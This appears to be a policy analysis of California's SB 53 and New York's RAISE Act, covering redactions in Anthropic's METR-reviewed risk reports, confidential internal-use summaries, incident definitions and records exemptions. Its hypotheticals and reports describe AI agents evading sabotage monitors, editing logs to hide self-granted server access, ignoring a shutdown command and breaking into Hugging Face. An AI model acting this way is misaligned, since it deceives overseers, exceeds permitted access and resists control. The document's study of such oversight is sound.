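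- whether the missing information affected any of their disagreements with the report.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to address only the first two, and neither law requires anyone to check the developer's answers.

The redactions were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that there were no hidden cuts.

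One set of redactions affected METR's assessment of the report's claims. Anthropic had removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, along with an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more computing. The information helped to show that the newer models had not become dramatically more capable. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep it private, but recommended a summary. Anthropic disclosed in the final report that it had shared this evidence with METR. The trade-secret claim seems strong, because competitors could learn something about Anthropic's training from such figures. But the public had to rely on METR for part of the argument that the models were safe.

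The second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions, each with a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The reviewers also thought "public safety and operational security" would have been a better label for the fifth. They concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but they thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

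To redact the mislabeled passage under SB 53, Anthropic would have to show that it contained a trade secret, not just commercially sensitive information. Anthropic might succeed, because the Civil Code's definition of a trade secret can cover business information as well as technical methods. The label "intellectual property" is also too broad, since it includes patents and copyrights, which protect material that is often public. A California State Senate press release used the same phrase to describe SB 53's redactions.

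Anthropic's reports probably fall outside the statutory rule. The company's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out the procedures for them, including redactions and external review. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* identifies a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one for complying with SB 53.

METR also learned facts that Anthropic had left out of the Opus 4.6 report without marking a redaction. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that staff had done a basic review of those environments. It also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published result suggested.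 This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more concerned that other experiments had undetected errors. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these facts. Such omissions can be harder for readers to deal with than redactions, because nothing in the text shows that information is missing.

The redactions in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company withheld them to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. Withholding them would fit the cybersecurity ground for redaction well, since a person or model that knew the weaknesses could exploit them. It also prevents the public from judging how serious they are.

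External review of these reports is not automatic. In April 2026, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an external review. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Reviewers may also have to withhold information. METR removed some material from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts had not changed the conclusions, and he considered the arrangement reasonable because the evaluation was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

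## Confidential summaries of risk from models used inside the company

The redaction rules apply only to published documents, and a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it has not released. The company's staff can use such a model for months to write software, run experiments or help build the next model, and automated agents running on it can do the same work around the clock. If the company never releases the model, the public may never learn about it.

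A model that only employees can use is less dangerous in one respect, because outsiders cannot ask it for help with a weapon. But it may have access to the company's code, computers and security systems, and staff may start using it before the company has finished testing it. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment". It also quoted the California Report's concern that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around oversight.

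Another concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the work of developing better AI. Much of that work would happen inside companies, using models the public had not seen. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

### The duty and its schedule

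Both states require a large frontier developer to send "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless another "reasonable" schedule is set, and the states differ on who sets it.

In California, the developer sets the schedule for these summaries and informs Cal OES of it in writing, under a clause quoted on the office's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The New York State Senate copied most of this wording, but in its version the developer requests a schedule and the state's office agrees to it.

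In California, a company that would rather report once a year can write to Cal OES and start doing so. If officials thought a year was too long, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable. In New York, the company would have to keep reporting every three months until the office accepted its request. The office could refuse, or agree on condition that the company also report whenever its staff began using a much more capable model.

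That condition would fill a gap in both laws. They require the summaries on a schedule, so a company does not have to notify the state before it starts using a new model internally. Even on the default schedule, officials might not learn of the model's risks until staff had been using it for almost three months.

In California, a developer that carried out assessments and followed the default schedule should have filed at least three summaries since January 2026. New York's first summaries are due in 2027.

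### What a summary can leave out

In both laws, this clause covers "any assessment" but does not require a company to carry one out, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarize. If a company is obliged to assess internal use, the obligation comes from its own published framework. OpenAI's framework applies the company's risk process to internal use "in some cases", and a commitment this limited also reduces what the state receives.

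A company with nothing to summarize does not have to say so. If a quarter passes without a filing, officials cannot tell whether the company made no assessment, chose a longer schedule and forgot to tell them, or broke the law.

The acts also do not define "internal use". The term clearly covers use by employees, but it is less clear whether it covers use by a sister company in the same corporate group or by contractors who work on the developer's systems. A company could argue that these are third parties, but giving a third party the model may count as deploying it, which would require a public transparency report. Most companies would therefore probably prefer to call the use internal.

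The biggest gap is that neither law lists what internal-use summaries must contain, though both list four things the form for incident reports must ask for, including the date and a plain description of what happened. Neither law sets a minimum depth for the summaries or requires the company to attach the assessment itself.

For example, a company might write a 60-page assessment of the AI agents that maintain its training software. To test the company's monitoring system, engineers had an agent attempt sabotage 100 times, and the system missed 12 attempts. The company could report to the state, "We assessed the risk of sabotage by coding agents and judged it to be low." Officials would not know about the 12 missed attempts, so they would not know to ask whether any of those attempts could have done serious damage.

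The company would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, and an Attorney General could argue that one sentence is not a "compliant" summary of 60 pages. But someone would first have to suspect a problem, most likely after a tip from an employee.

New York's office can fix much of this by writing rules. It could ask every company for the same basic facts, such as which models staff used, which tests the company ran and which safeguards failed. It could also require a short notice when a company did no assessment. Cal OES has no comparable power. It can suggest a format, but companies could ignore it.

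The laws also don't expressly require the state office to read internal-use summaries, though both require it to review developers' incident reports. An office would be unwise to leave the summaries unread, but if it had too few staff, it would have a legal reason to deal with incidents first.

### Who may read the summaries inside the agencies

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know the information". New York requires "reasonable" precautions to restrict them to "personnel authorized to know".

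California's wording is stricter about both who may see the summaries and how they must be protected. A senior Cal OES official should not see a summary just because they are curious about a company's unreleased models, whereas New York's office could authorize its whole technical team in advance. If a summary leaked, California would also find it harder than New York to justify having skipped a precaution because it was expensive.

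In practice the difference may be small, because an agency can create the need to know by assigning someone a task. An analyst assigned to compare all the companies' summaries needs to read all of them. That comparison may be the most valuable use of the documents, since it could reveal that one company had found a danger its competitors had not looked for. California's rule is more likely to get in the way when the analyst wants a quick opinion from a colleague, such as a biologist with no regular role in the program.

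Both states also exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so these access rules largely determine who outside the company ever reads them.

### How the assessments became confidential

SB 53 did not always treat this information as secret. Senator Scott Wiener described the July 2025 version as a public "transparency requirement" for the largest AI companies. The bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show no confidential channel for internal-use assessments until September.

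According to the committee, the amendments of 5 September took risk assessments of internally used models out of the bill's public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries for Cal OES. Legislators and advocates had little time to consider this change before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and the committee cautioned that some groups might not yet have updated their positions.

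The committee said the amendments responded to "opposition concerns". The same package cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, also reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee did not say which opponent asked for which change, so its analysis does not show who wanted internal-use assessments kept from the public.

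The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. Still unhappy after the September amendments, the groups called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES. They argued that the requirements could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards".

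Theft is a reasonable concern, but the groups' other argument is weaker. They claimed that the California Report "warns against this level of disclosure", and quoted its advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully. That advice is about what to tell the public and when, so it is hardly an objection to giving a state office a confidential summary. According to the same passage, companies can publish general details about risks, which if anything supports a public version.

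### Was full secrecy necessary?

The best argument for secrecy is that a candid assessment would be useful to competitors and hackers. Competitors could learn what an unreleased model can do and how much of its research the company has automated, and hackers could learn where the company's monitoring fails. Anthropic gave a similar reason for some of the redactions in its August 2026 risk report.

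Publication could also discourage assessments, because the duty applies only to those a company actually makes. A company that feared bad headlines could promise fewer assessments in its framework.

Lawmakers evidently thought a general account of how a company manages risk from internal use was safe to publish, because the published framework must already include one. But a framework describes procedures, so a reader could learn from it that a company tests its internal models for sabotage without learning that one of them failed.

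Lawmakers could have required companies to publish the summaries with redactions where necessary, as they must with other safety documents. Anthropic's sabotage reports suggest that this can work, since they had few redactions and METR mostly accepted them. But those reports concerned models already on sale, and a company has more to hide about a model its competitors do not know exists.

Secrecy therefore seems justified for technical details and for weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, but it is harder to justify for the whole summary. A company could disclose the date of each assessment, and whether it led to new safeguards, without revealing much sensitive information.

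A company may still have to publish some of this information when it releases the model. Its transparency report must then summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that it carried out under its framework. Read literally, this requirement includes any assessment covering the months when only employees used the model. A company could argue that the September amendments were meant to keep such assessments private, and the committee's account would support that argument. The texts do not settle the point. If the literal reading is right, the information stays confidential only until the model is released, or permanently if it never is.

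### The Cal OES portal and the people behind it

Developers submit their summaries through a secure online portal, which also accepts incident reports from developers and the public. On the portal's public page, Cal OES asks for "periodic summaries" and quotes the statute, but it offers no template and no guidance on what a good summary contains.

The page is under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES that the Governor of California (2026) described in August as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. The center is a sensible place to send reports about stolen model weights or AI-driven hacking, but a less obvious choice for judging whether a model could help make a pathogen or whether a company has good evidence that its agents are not deceiving it.

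The state has been looking for people who can make such judgments. In April 2026, the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that places scientists in state government, advertised for an *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor’s Office of Emergency Services* (2026). The adviser would work full-time at Cal OES for at least a year, ideally starting in May, for roughly $190,000 to $220,000. CCST preferred candidates with a doctorate or equivalent experience, ten years in technology or cybersecurity, and a record of training and deploying frontier models. It planned to advertise more junior posts soon after.

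The first quarterly summaries would already have been due by May, so Cal OES may have received them before it had its senior adviser. SB 53 limits the summaries to "personnel" with a need to know but does not define "personnel." The adviser would probably qualify by working full-time inside the agency, despite being employed by CCST rather than the state.

At least one specialist, Michael Chen, has joined Cal OES. He worked on Singer and colleagues' report while at the University of Oxford. This spring, California's Attorney General advertised for a technical adviser and a technology lawyer whose work would be relevant to enforcing SB 53, and New York sought a deputy director to run its new office, at a salary of about $173,000 to $214,000.

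Cal OES's budget will limit how closely it can read the summaries. The Assembly's floor analysis quotes an estimate that the agency's yearly costs under SB 53 "may be in the low millions of dollars". That money has to pay for handling the summaries, reviewing incident reports, writing the annual report and drafting any regulations.

Before the bill passed, Anthropic wrote a letter of support, which the committee quoted. In it, Anthropic listed the summaries among the bill's requirements and wrote that these requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Its examples were its published safety policy and system cards, so the letter gives little idea of what Anthropic would tell the state in private.

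### Proposals for closer checks

Cal OES has no routine right to see the assessment behind a summary, question the staff who wrote it or test the model. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", which overstates Cal OES's powers over internal use. Neither state's office can order a company to stop using a model internally, however alarming the summary. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, made the broader objection that "mere transparency is insufficient".

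California's government has since moved towards that view. In September 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which requested advice on several possible changes to the law. One was to have independent organizations verify the "risk assessments" that companies must file. Since companies file only summaries of their internal-use assessments, a verifier would need access to much more than the state now receives. Another was to place such organizations inside the large developers' laboratories, where they would audit the developers periodically and could examine models long before release.

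The state published its recommendations on 18 November, as the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment, more transparency about automated AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The first two would give the state evidence about internal models beyond the developer's own summary. The legislature would have to change the law before any of them could bind a company.

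## Confidential reports of safety incidents

Both laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to tell the state about some things that have already gone wrong, which the laws call critical safety incidents. Reports go to Cal OES and, from January 2027, to the New York office. That office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

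### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature and the New York State Senate define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any one of four events:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
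4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the developer does not have to report the theft until it results in an injury. That injury might happen months later and in another country, and the developer would have to connect it to a copy of the model it can no longer monitor. Any bodily injury is enough, even a minor one, but the theft would not fall into this category if the thief used the model only to steal money from bank accounts.

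On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when a disaster reaches the scale in the legal definition, such as more than 50 deaths. By then officials would probably know about the disaster, and would mainly learn from the report that an AI model had contributed to it. The threshold could arguably be lower, because the text mentions only "harm". If a developer had foreseen that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attack with such a weapon killed ten people, an Attorney General might argue that the risk had materialized.

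Neither act defines "loss of control". The phrase would presumably cover an agent that ignored a shutdown command and injured a factory worker. If the same agent destroyed $900 million of machinery without hurting anyone, the loss of control would not count.

Deception is the only category of incident that does not require harm, but it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer or openly ignoring a restriction does not count. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit this kind of deception. If a model falsified its logs to fool the developer's monitors during a test of its hacking skills, the exception probably would not apply.

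The condition about increased catastrophic risk leaves the most room for judgment, because neither act explains how to measure the increase. Suppose a coding agent edits its activity log to hide that it gave itself access to a restricted server. An engineer might see this as evidence that the model could escape control in a more dangerous setting. A company lawyer could reply that the server held nothing important and that one edited log is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Both positions are defensible, but if the company adopts the lawyer's, the state may never learn about the disagreement.

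### How California narrowed the definition

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier definition in July 2025. The table compares it with the final one.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
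| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The definition of catastrophic harm became broader in one respect, because the casualty threshold fell, but narrower in others. A series of linked attacks no longer clearly counts as one event. The July text also covered cyberattacks in which a model merely assisted, while the final text covers only those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

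In September, the committee listed changes made to address opposition, including limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also traces the death-or-injury condition to the last round of amendments. It is unclear who asked for this condition. Soon after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

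Supporters had considered even the broader list narrow. The Senate's floor analysis quotes a letter in which the Secure AI Project (one of the bill's sponsors) and its allies praised a "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". The letter refers to developers reporting to the Attorney General, so it evidently describes the bill before the September amendments.

A short list spares a small state office from sorting through minor security problems and gives companies fewer borderline cases to argue about. But the legislature required reports in order to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen model is an emerging risk on the day of the theft, and a warning is much less useful after the first injury. At least for stolen weights, the July wording seems better, since successful thefts should be rare enough for officials to handle.

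SB 53's definition of a safety incident did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener calls this omission a mistake, according to the same article. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

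SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition there includes unauthorized access to weights that causes a loss of property, even if the model is below the computing threshold. It helps determine which employees are protected but does not affect what companies must report. An employee whose job is to prevent costly thefts of weights may therefore be protected, even though the company would not have to report such a theft.

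### What a report must contain

Each state's reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A few sentences could be enough for an incident report. The list of required contents does not include the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause, or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. The states can add questions to their forms, and New York's office could make answering them compulsory through its rules.

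A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report, but neither act expressly requires it to do so, even if it first reported one injury and later discovered five more.

Members of the public can also report incidents. In California, they use the same Cal OES portal as developers. An injured person, a customer or an outside researcher could file a report, though few of them would know whether a company had been using a model internally. Both offices must review reports from developers but don't have to review those from the public.

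California also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. New York left that sentence out.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

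New York's reference to reasonable belief may matter as much as its shorter deadline. A company in California could argue that it does not discover an incident until its investigation has confirmed that the event meets every part of the definition. A court might reject that argument, but SB 53 does not rule it out. In New York, a company cannot delay the deadline by putting off that conclusion.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted more flexibility, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the final act includes neither. Their concern is reasonable, but it is largely resolved because the form is short and a company can report what it knows, then amend the report later. The objection has more force against New York's 72-hour deadline, because engineers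 may still be trying to stop the problem at that point.

### The 24-hour warning

Both states have a separate rule for emergencies. If a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or another public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

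New York's 24-hour warning is probably required in addition to the 72-hour report, since the warning can go to a different body. The Assembly committee read California's nearly identical wording that way, explaining that a developer that had alerted law enforcement would "still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. The law firm Davis Polk (2026), however, describes New York's rule as shortening the 72-hour deadline to 24 hours.

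The committee's example was a company that detects that its model helped develop a biological weapon. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm. If nobody has released the weapon, the situation may not meet that definition, even if the danger is imminent. A California court might still apply the rule, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Even if the rule doesn't apply, most companies would presumably call the police.

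### The federal substitute

Either state can let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own. The state office must first adopt a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets the standard. The standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document does not have to require developers to report to the state.

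A developer that wants to use the federal standard instead declares this to the state office. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates state law. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that chose to rely on it. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

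In New York, a developer that uses the substitute must send the office a copy of each federally required incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES might receive no reports from that developer to include in its annual summary. The Assembly committee hoped the substitute might lead to a national standard, which would spare companies from filing similar reports in several places. But California could have required a copy and still avoided most of the duplication.

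The two states might also reach different decisions about the same federal rule. For example, a ten-day federal deadline would be shorter than California's but much longer than New York's.

The substitute appears to be unused so far. When Davis Polk reviewed the final RAISE Act, it found that no federal incident-reporting standard of this kind existed, and neither state is known to have designated one since.

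### A timeline for an invented incident

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to run the cooling system at its data center near Sacramento. Staff in its New York office also use the model, so both laws apply. On Friday 26 February 2027, a pump restarts during repairs and scalds a technician. Managers suspect a faulty switch. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, engineers find logs showing that the model ignored a shutdown command and restarted the pump. The model also controls pumps at two other sites in California, and the engineers have not yet managed to disconnect it.

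The table counts from the discovery of the logs and assumes that the company uses all the time it has.

| Time | What the company must do | What California's officials know | What New York's officials know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (2 March) | Warn an appropriate authority, because workers at the other sites are in danger | A local fire department, for example, knows about the danger; Cal OES may not | Nothing |
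| Day 3 (4 March) | Report to the New York office | Cal OES may still know nothing | The four required items |
| Day 15 (16 March) | Report to Cal OES | Cal OES has the four required items | The same as on day 3, unless the company has amended its report |

New York officials would learn about an accident in California 12 days before Cal OES did, unless someone told Cal OES sooner. The RAISE Act applies because the model operates partly in New York, regardless of where the injury happened.

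The gap could be longer if the company finished its investigation on 12 March and claimed to have discovered the incident only then. It would then put its California deadline at 27 March, but its New York deadline would still be 4 March because the logs already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

Neither law requires the company to tell the public or its customers what happened, or to tell the technician that an AI model restarted the pump. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, might require it to report the injury. If a journalist asked about the accident, the company could decline to comment. Blaming the switch after finding the logs would be riskier, but it would break the ban on misleading statements only if the answer concerned catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk.

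If the technician had stepped clear of the hot water and it had only ruined some equipment, the company would not have had to report to either state, because damaged equipment does not count as reportable harm and the model disobeyed openly instead of deceiving anyone. It is also unclear whether the 24-hour rule would have required a warning about the other two sites, even though the workers there would have been in just as much danger.

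## What the state may withhold, share and summarize

A Sacramento journalist who heard about the scalded technician could ask Cal OES for the company's incident report. California and New York both give the public a general right to obtain government records, including reports that developers file with a state office. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt most of the confidential reports, so Cal OES would probably refuse.

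### How a records request works

Under the California Public Records Act, anyone can request a record from a state or local agency without giving a reason. The agency has 10 days to decide whether it must release the record and can take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, though the documents may arrive later. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must normally remove that part and release the rest. A person whose request is refused can go straight to court. The judge can read the disputed record in private, and an agency that loses usually has to pay the requester's legal costs.

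New York's Freedom of Information Law gives an agency five business days to release a record, refuse, or acknowledge the request and estimate when it will answer. After a refusal, the requester has to appeal within the agency before going to court.

In both states, the agency must prove that an exemption applies, and courts read exemptions narrowly.

### What the general exemptions would have protected

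Cal OES could have withheld parts of an incident report even without SB 53. California's Public Records Act incorporates a rule of evidence that protects trade secrets unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. Another exemption covers complaints to certain agencies, including Cal OES and the Attorney General, and investigations by those agencies. Under a general balancing test, any agency may also withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure.

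New York's law lists specific kinds of harm that justify withholding information, rather than applying a general balancing test. An agency may withhold trade secrets, as well as business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. It may also withhold information whose release could endanger someone's life, interfere with a law enforcement investigation, or weaken the computer security of an organization that shared information with the state.

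These exemptions would probably have covered the dangerous parts of the report on the pump accident. For example, a court might have let Cal OES withhold an explanation of how the model got around the shutdown command. Cal OES would have had more trouble withholding the date, or the fact that an AI model had restarted a pump and burned someone. Its best argument for withholding everything would have been the exemption for complaints and investigations, but a routine report that every developer must file is not clearly a complaint or part of an investigation.

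The special exemptions therefore mainly protect the less sensitive parts of a report. The best argument for this is predictability. An engineer describing an alarming failure does not have to guess how a judge will later weigh each sentence, and a small state office does not have to defend its redactions in court. But nobody outside government can insist on seeing even a harmless fact, however strong the public interest in it.

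### The special exemptions

The California Legislature exempted these records from the entire Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, internal-use summaries, and reports from protected employees. The Act's duty to release the harmless parts of a document therefore does not apply to them.

The list of exempt records does not include frameworks, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have exempted their equivalent, along with auditors' reports. If the Attorney General obtained an unredacted framework by subpoena, the office would have to rely on the general exemptions to withhold it. The exemption for investigations would probably be enough.

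California's constitution required a finding to support these exemptions, and the one in SB 53 is a single sentence in section 6 about what the reports "may contain". A requester could argue that this sentence is insufficient to justify withholding whole reports, but courts would probably be reluctant to overturn an exemption on that ground.

The constitution is more likely to matter in disputes about the exemption's boundaries, because it requires courts to interpret limits on access narrowly. If that requirement conflicts with SB 53's provision that the act be read liberally, the constitution prevails, so California courts should decide close cases in the requester's favor.

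New York's constitution does not require such a finding, and the RAISE Act has none. The Act's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), exempts incident reports, reports of internal-use assessments, and "any report" that the New York office passes to another government body.

### Records that may fall outside the exemptions

There are no known court rulings on either exemption, and no known requests or refusals involving California's reports. For now, the limits of the exemptions depend on how one reads the statutes.

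New York's exemption for internal-use assessments appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section, which contains both the duty and the public transparency rules. New York's drafters moved the duty to another section but seem to have kept the old cross-reference.

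A requester could argue that the summaries are not exempt, since courts read exemptions narrowly. That argument would probably fail, because Section 1421 deals with documents that companies publish anyway, and on a literal reading this part of the exemption would protect almost nothing. The act also requires a system for submitting the summaries "confidentially". Still, the legislature could easily correct the section number before anyone litigates it.

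The exemptions leave a larger gap for the 24-hour emergency warning. Both states exempt incident reports submitted to their AI office, but the warning can go elsewhere, such as to the fire department in the pump accident. The journalist could ask the department for the warning, and SB 53's exemption would not clearly apply. A police force could withhold the warning under the exemption for complaints and investigations, but a fire department would have a weaker claim to that exemption and might have to rely on the balancing test. New York's wording leaves a similar gap.

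A report about an event below the legal threshold may also lack protection. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. If a company voluntarily reported such an event to Cal OES, a requester could argue that the report was not "a report of a critical safety incident" and was therefore not exempt from disclosure. The company could reply that it had reported a possible incident and left the classification to officials. If the requester won, voluntary reports would have less protection than mandatory ones.

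Governor Newsom plans to change the law. California's September order asked for advice on extending the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to Newsom, the November recommendations also propose more incident reporting. Because the exemption uses the same term as the reporting duty, a broader definition would give officials more information and automatically exempt more of it from disclosure. None of the four topics listed in the order concerns the exemption.

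Both offices will also create or receive records that neither act mentions. The table gives a likely reading for four of them.

| Record | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A log showing how many reports have arrived | Probably open, since a bare number is hard to withhold under the balancing test | Probably open, because the exemption for internal documents excludes statistics |
| A letter about how often a company will send internal-use summaries | Probably open, since the letter is not itself a summary | Probably open, unless the schedule reveals sensitive business information |
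| Emails between officials and a company about an incident | Partly open; passages that repeat the report are probably exempt | Much the same |
| A staff analysis of several reports | Mostly closed, because the balancing test often protects officials' deliberations | Opinions closed; facts open unless they come from exempt reports |

A journalist with copies of the letters about reporting schedules sent to Cal OES could find out which companies had chosen to report less often than every three months, without seeing any summaries. A company with no letter on file should be reporting every three months if it has carried out assessments.

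A requester who wants a number should ask for the log or spreadsheet that contains it, because the right of access applies to records and officials generally do not have to write answers to questions.

### Whether officials may release an exempt report

A public-records exemption usually lets an agency withhold a record but does not forbid releasing it. New York's highest court took this view in *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), and California courts generally do the same. Officials who want to warn hospitals about a dangerous failure could therefore consider publishing part of an incident report, unless another law prohibits it.

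Both states limit which staff may read internal-use summaries, and publishing one would be very hard to reconcile with either limit.

Neither act has an access rule of this kind for incident reports. SB 53 does list the government bodies to which officials may send them, and a company could argue that the list excludes everyone else. Cal OES has also made publication harder by inviting developers and the public, on its web page, to "confidentially submit" incident reports too, although the legislature used "confidentially" only for internal-use summaries. A company could argue that it relied on that promise when deciding how much to write.

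The company could also try to block publication in court. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a California appeals court allowed a teacher to sue to prevent the release of records about an investigation, although the teacher lost. A developer that sued would have to show that the law prohibited the release. It would have a good chance if the report contained trade secrets, but probably not if the report was merely embarrassing.

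California officials also cannot easily share a report with one trusted researcher and refuse it to everyone else, because giving an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption. Sharing the record with a government agency that agrees to keep it confidential does not waive the exemption, so officials who want an outside expert's advice would be safer bringing the expert into government.

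The exemptions do not bind the developer or members of the public who report an incident, so both can publish their own reports at any time.

### Passing reports to other officials

Both acts let officials share some confidential reports within government, but differ on what officials can share, with whom, and how cautious they must be.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share | Cal OES and the Attorney General | The New York office |
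| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Employee reports | Yes | No such reports under the act |
| Recipients | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other "governmental entities" |
| Risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them |

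SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports with California's legislators and governor but does not require them to, although CalMatters (2025) reported that the reports "will be shared," perhaps with redactions. A legislator who hears about an incident can ask for the report, but Cal OES can refuse. A legislative committee might then have to consider a subpoena.

SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to share internal-use summaries with the Attorney General, which may weaken enforcement because only the Attorney General can sue over them. Suppose Cal OES receives the one-sentence summary, described earlier, of a 60-page sabotage assessment. Officials could argue that lawyers considering a lawsuit have a "specific need to know". A company could reply that the legislature listed the two kinds of report that officials may share and left this one out. In practice, Cal OES could probably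 tell the Attorney General that a filing looked inadequate, and the Attorney General could then demand the assessment from the company.

New York avoids this problem because its office must consider sending both incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state's Attorney General "as appropriate". The office can also consider how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues, and whether agencies need to coordinate.

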